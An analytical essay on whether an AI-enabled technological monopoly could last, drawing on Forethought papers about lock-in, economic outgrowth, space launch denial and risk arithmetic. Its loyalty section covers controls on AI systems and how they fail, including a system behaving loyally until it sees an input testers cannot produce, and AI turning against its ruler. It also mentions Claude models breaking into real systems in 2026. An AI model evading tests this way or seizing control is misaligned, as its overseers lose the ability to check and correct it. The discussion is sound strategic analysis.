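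The same reasoning applies to experiments. If research speed varies with the square roots of both the number of researchers and the compute for experiments, a hundred times as many AI researchers would make research ten times as fast with the same compute. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, the extra researchers would not speed it up at all. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders cannot judge how close one might be.

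Limited compute would keep an automated leader from pulling ahead as quickly as the number of its AI researchers might suggest. It would also limit what a thief could do with stolen weights, because the same chips have to run both the AI researchers and their experiments. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Under the same formula, a thief with a seventh of the leader's chips could run a seventh as many AI researchers and experiments, and would progress a seventh as fast. It would catch up on the day of the theft, but a year later it would be about ten months of the leader's progress behind. Repeated thefts could keep closing the gap.

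A list of the leader's results could be almost as valuable as the weights to a follower with few chips. Suppose the leader runs 1,000 large experiments in a year and 20 of them lead to improvements. A follower with a seventh of the leader's chips would need seven years to repeat them all, but if it learned which 20 had worked, it could repeat those in about seven weeks. A departing employee could remember many of the 20, and so could an executive who had read only the AI researchers' summaries.

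## Whether a technological monopoly could last indefinitely

Past monopolies on technology depended on people, who could leave, rebel or die. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by advanced AI would not have this weakness and could last for millions of years, though they say little about how likely this is. How long it lasted would depend largely on whether it could keep lowering its yearly risk of losing control.

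### The dominant institution

The argument concerns a future in which AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. It assumes an institution, such as a world government, with three characteristics:

- It has uncontested military and economic dominance.
- It can make any number of AI systems that stay loyal to its goals.
- It tries to survive and keep its power for as long as possible.

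Finnveden and colleagues reason that, given these assumptions, loyal AI systems could do all the work an institution depends on, from policing to producing energy, so it could ignore strikes and mutinies. People could then threaten the institution only by taking action against it, and it could have enough AI systems to watch them all. Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that any real institution will get this far.

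The institution might not need to watch people very closely. It would have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution of similar strength, and from leaving for parts of space it did not control, where they could build a rival. Finnveden and colleagues think it could probably let people say what they liked, because its AI supporters would stay loyal anyway.

Even constant individual surveillance might become affordable. In 2022, chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching one person for a year would cost $87,600, and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, or six times the world's annual output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to about 6 percent of present output. The paper cites past price declines by factors of between 6 and 300 per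 decade.

### Whether dominance has to be worldwide

A ruler can deny his own subjects a technology without dominating the world. North Korea's ruling family has held power since 1948 despite having much stronger enemies, and it keeps nearly all its people off the internet. But such a regime survives partly because its enemies choose not to attack. Control at home cannot guarantee that they never will, and losing a war can end the regime, as it ended Nazi Germany after 12 years.

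Foreign countries can also weaken a regime by example. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system when they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

An entrenched power could come to dominate the world by conquest, by agreement, or by outgrowing everyone else. Tom Davidson considers the last of these in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Once AI and robots can do all work, an economy can turn its output directly into more workers, so a bigger economy may grow faster. In Davidson's simplest model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t) after t years, where k is a constant.

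If two economies start at 60 and 40, each grows at a rate proportional to its output, and the larger one grows at 3 percent a year at first, they reach 600 and 100 after 30 years. Three years later they reach 6,000 and 118, so the larger one has 98 percent of the total. Soon afterwards the larger economy's output would become infinite, which is impossible, so growth would have to level off at some point.

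The smaller economy falls behind in this model because it neither trades with the larger one nor copies it. If other countries traded with each other, the leader would need more than half of the world's output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter, but together with its allies it has more than half. Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. To prevent copying, the government would have to stop American companies from selling AI services and robots to most of the world, at great expense.

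A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the essay's version on the forum LessWrong, replies that leaks would stop once AI did all the sensitive work. Rivals could still make the same discoveries themselves, as OpenAI did with Anthropic's encryption result. Outgrowing the world therefore looks more plausible for a large bloc that shuts out a few countries than for one country on its own.

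### Whether the AI systems would stay loyal

The assumption of reliable loyalty is the weakest part of the argument at present. Finnveden and colleagues accept that people know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people. They suggest several methods that an institution could use once the technology improved:

- return its AI systems regularly to an earlier, well-tested state
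- put copies of them in simulated crises to see whether they betray it
- have several copies judge important decisions separately and follow the majority
- examine their internal computations for signs of disloyalty

Voting among copies of a model works very well against random errors. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of making the wrong decision, a majority of nine independent copies will be wrong about once in 80 million decisions. But the copies share the same training, and if it left a hidden flaw, all nine could make the same mistake at once.

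Testing could also miss disloyalty, because an AI system might behave loyally until it saw something its testers could not produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges this problem and suggests supervising a system whenever it receives such an unusual input, but the supervisors would have to be loyal too.

Current AI systems, such as the Claude models that broke into real computer systems in 2026, are far from this standard. The problem may still be solvable, since a dominant institution could spend decades and a large share of the world's wealth on it. But a ruler who handed his army to AI systems today would be taking an enormous risk. If they turned against him, the monopoly might survive under their control.

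### Whether the rulers would stay united

Loyal AI would protect a ruling group from its soldiers and police, but not from its own members. Davidson illustrates the danger with 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. A group of 51 could trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on until only two were left. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group, since most of them would later lose everything.

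Davidson gives several reasons why the group might hold together anyway. An alliance of democracies might share an ideology that gave no member a reason to break away. If the dominant power were a single country, its government could stop half of its economy from splitting off. The members could also build AI systems to enforce their original agreement, but this would work only if they all trusted the systems and nobody could secretly change the systems' instructions.

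Death also breaks up ruling groups. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Medicine might one day stop aging, but most of the danger to dictators comes from other people. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which *AGI and Lock-in* cites, indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged.

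### Closing off space

An entrenched power might deny its rivals access to a place, such as space, instead of a device. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever controlled the rest of the solar system could have far more energy than everyone on Earth combined.

The United States has a huge lead in space launch. SpaceX launches nearly 80 percent of the payload sent to space, according to Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026). Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why the American share might reach about 99 percent once SpaceX's Starship rocket is in service, and whether the United States could then "pull up the ladder" behind it.

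A 99 percent share would not stop anyone else from launching a rocket. To deny rivals access to space, the United States would have to stop their launches. Its lead may not last either, since the USCC, a US government commission, found in *The Final Frontier* (2025) that China was closing the gap.

**Interceptors.** President Trump's Golden Dome missile defence plan includes satellites that would ram missiles while their engines were still burning. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate how many satellites this would take. An interceptor's reach is roughly its speed multiplied by the time it has left after the defender detects the launch and decides to fire. If that takes 45 seconds and the interceptor flies at 4 kilometres a second:

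| Target | Burn time | Interceptor's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-burning missile | 100 seconds | 220 km |
| Russian SS-18 missile | About 250 seconds | 820 km |
| Typical rocket to orbit | About 500 seconds | 1,820 km |

The area an interceptor can cover grows with the square of its reach, so one interceptor could cover about five times as much area against a rocket to orbit as against an SS-18 missile. Countries also launch space rockets one at a time, whereas they might fire hundreds of missiles at once. A system too small to stop a nuclear attack might therefore still stop a rival's space programme.

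Keeping up such a blockade would be expensive and dangerous. Stein and colleagues estimate that missile defence would take several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, at an initial cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. About a fifth would need replacing each year, so a $200 billion system would cost around $40 billion a year to maintain. Stein and colleagues also think Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures.

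Those countries already seem to be looking for ways to attack large groups of satellites. The Space Review describes leaked documents about a Russian-Chinese plan to jam, hack and destroy SpaceX's Starlink satellites. One Chinese presentation called Starlink a "space blockade" and proposed cheap weapons that could destroy satellites faster than SpaceX could replace them. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but hold back from using them.

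A country could also try to keep rivals out of space by filling the orbits around Earth with fragments that would wreck passing spacecraft. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) finds that blocking launches this way would be difficult, because a rocket leaving Earth spends only about eight minutes in the crowded region. At present, a collision would end the mission of about one launch in two million. In a very bad case, with 500,000 times the present danger, 78 percent of launches would still get through.

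An attacker would need about a million tons of debris, broken into pieces of the most damaging size and placed at the most damaging altitudes, to make ordinary launches unfeasible. Only about 15,000 tons of human-made objects are in orbit now. Better shielding would raise the amount needed. The debris would also destroy the attacker's own satellites, and the attacker would have to keep replacing the debris as it fell back to Earth. Forethought worries most about a country that first set up a self-sustaining base beyond Earth and then tried to stop others from following.

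Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* compares armed satellites to the fleets that once controlled sea routes. Navies had an advantage because much of the world's shipping has to pass through a few straits, whereas there is no "Gibraltar-style" chokepoint on the way to space.

A country can legally exclude others from some places by getting there first. The Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim the Moon as territory, but *Return to the Moon* (2026) points out that the treaty also lets them control access to their own bases and requires others to avoid harmful interference. In practice, this permits exclusive use of parts of the surface.

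*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that a small head start could grow into control of the sun's energy. In its scenario, machines mine asteroids to build solar panels, which power more mining. If the first country invested $500 million, a country that started four years later would need $40 billion to catch up. One commenter replies that every country with such machines would start using them as soon as it could, so a long head start is unlikely. Another doubts that anyone could do this secretly, since most of the technology does not exist and would take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme.

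### The arithmetic of duration

At a constant 1 percent yearly risk of failing, a monopoly has an even chance of lasting about 69 years and only a 0.004 percent chance of lasting 1,000. If the risk instead starts at a yearly rate of h and falls smoothly, halving every T years, the monopoly has some chance of never failing. The total risk over all future time is then h × T ÷ ln 2, and the chance of never failing is e raised to minus that number.

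| Yearly risk at the start | Time for the risk to halve | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never halves | 0% |
| 1% | 100 years | 24% |
| 1% | 50 years | 49% |
| 1% | 10 years | 87% |
| 5% | 10 years | 49% |

People who agree that a new monopoly would have a 1 percent yearly risk of ending can still disagree about whether it could last forever, because that depends on whether the risk falls fast enough. An example of too slow a fall is a risk that starts at 1 percent and drops to half a percent after a century, a third of a percent after two centuries, and so on. The monopoly would then have a 9 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 0.1 percent chance of lasting 100,000.

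How long the monopoly is likely to last also depends on whether its annual risk of ending ever stops falling. If that risk halved every decade until it reached 0.01 percent and then stayed there, the monopoly would have a 79 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, but only a 32 percent chance of lasting 10,000 and almost no chance of lasting 100,000.

The risk would probably fall for a while, because a dominant institution could learn from failed plots, replace unreliable officials with AI and keep copies of everything important in many places. Finnveden and colleagues point out that it would not have to be very stable at first, since it could make itself secure for a few decades and use that time to become secure for centuries.

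An institution can learn only from failures it survives, so it would get little practice at preventing a disaster that comes once in 10,000 years and destroys it the first time. Central control could make such disasters worse, because one software flaw might affect every part of the system. *AGI and Lock-in* names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about whether others could gain enough power to threaten the institution.

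Past governments are limited evidence about how long a technological monopoly could last, since none of them could replace its people with loyal machines. Uncertainty about the yearly risk of the monopoly ending raises the chance that it lasts very long. If there is a 90 percent chance that the yearly risk is 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 0.001 percent, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 10 percent. Nearly all of that comes from the small possibility that the monopoly is extremely stable.

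The same arithmetic should worry people who want to prevent a permanent monopoly. If such a monopoly had a 0.1 percent chance of forming each year, there would be a 63 percent chance of it forming within 1,000 years.

### Freezing technology and reaching its limits

Technology may eventually stop improving because people and AI have discovered nearly everything useful. Davidson thinks this could end a monopoly. If a country produced 90 percent of the world's output only because its technology was better, other countries would catch up once it had nothing left to discover. Finnveden and colleagues think the end of progress could instead make a monopoly more secure, because no new invention could upset it.

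Whether a technological monopoly could last indefinitely depends on what the leader controls when progress stops. If its only advantage is better methods, rivals can catch up by copying or rediscovering them, because the methods are no longer improving. If it also has 90 percent of the available energy, it can run nine times as many AI systems and build nine times as many weapons as everyone else combined, even with identical technology. Davidson therefore sees space as a way to turn a temporary lead into a permanent one.

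A ruler could instead stop progress early by banning research. This would make the AI systems' loyalty easier to check, since nobody would have to test systems more capable than the testers. A ruler with no foreign rivals would also have little reason to risk the replacement effect for the sake of growth. But the ban would leave his AI weaker than the best that someone could build, so a secret group that made a large advance in algorithms might overtake him. He could continue the research himself and lock away the results, but then he would have to trust somebody with them.

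National economies have recently doubled about every 30 years. If they would otherwise have kept doing so, a freeze that stopped growth for a century would leave people with about a tenth of the income they could have had, and without any medicines researchers would have discovered in that time. The ruler might not care much, especially if AI had already made society very rich, and his subjects would have no freer country to compare their own with.

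Over very long periods, stagnation would endanger the ruler too. One estimate puts the risk of a natural disaster that permanently ruins humanity at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which leaves a 37 percent chance of getting through a million years. An institution run by AI could do better, because machines don't catch diseases and could use nuclear power if dust blocked the sun. But it would need to develop those machines before halting technological progress. It would also need spacecraft that could reach other stars, since the sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years. Any discovery made while it was developing this technology might help a challenger.
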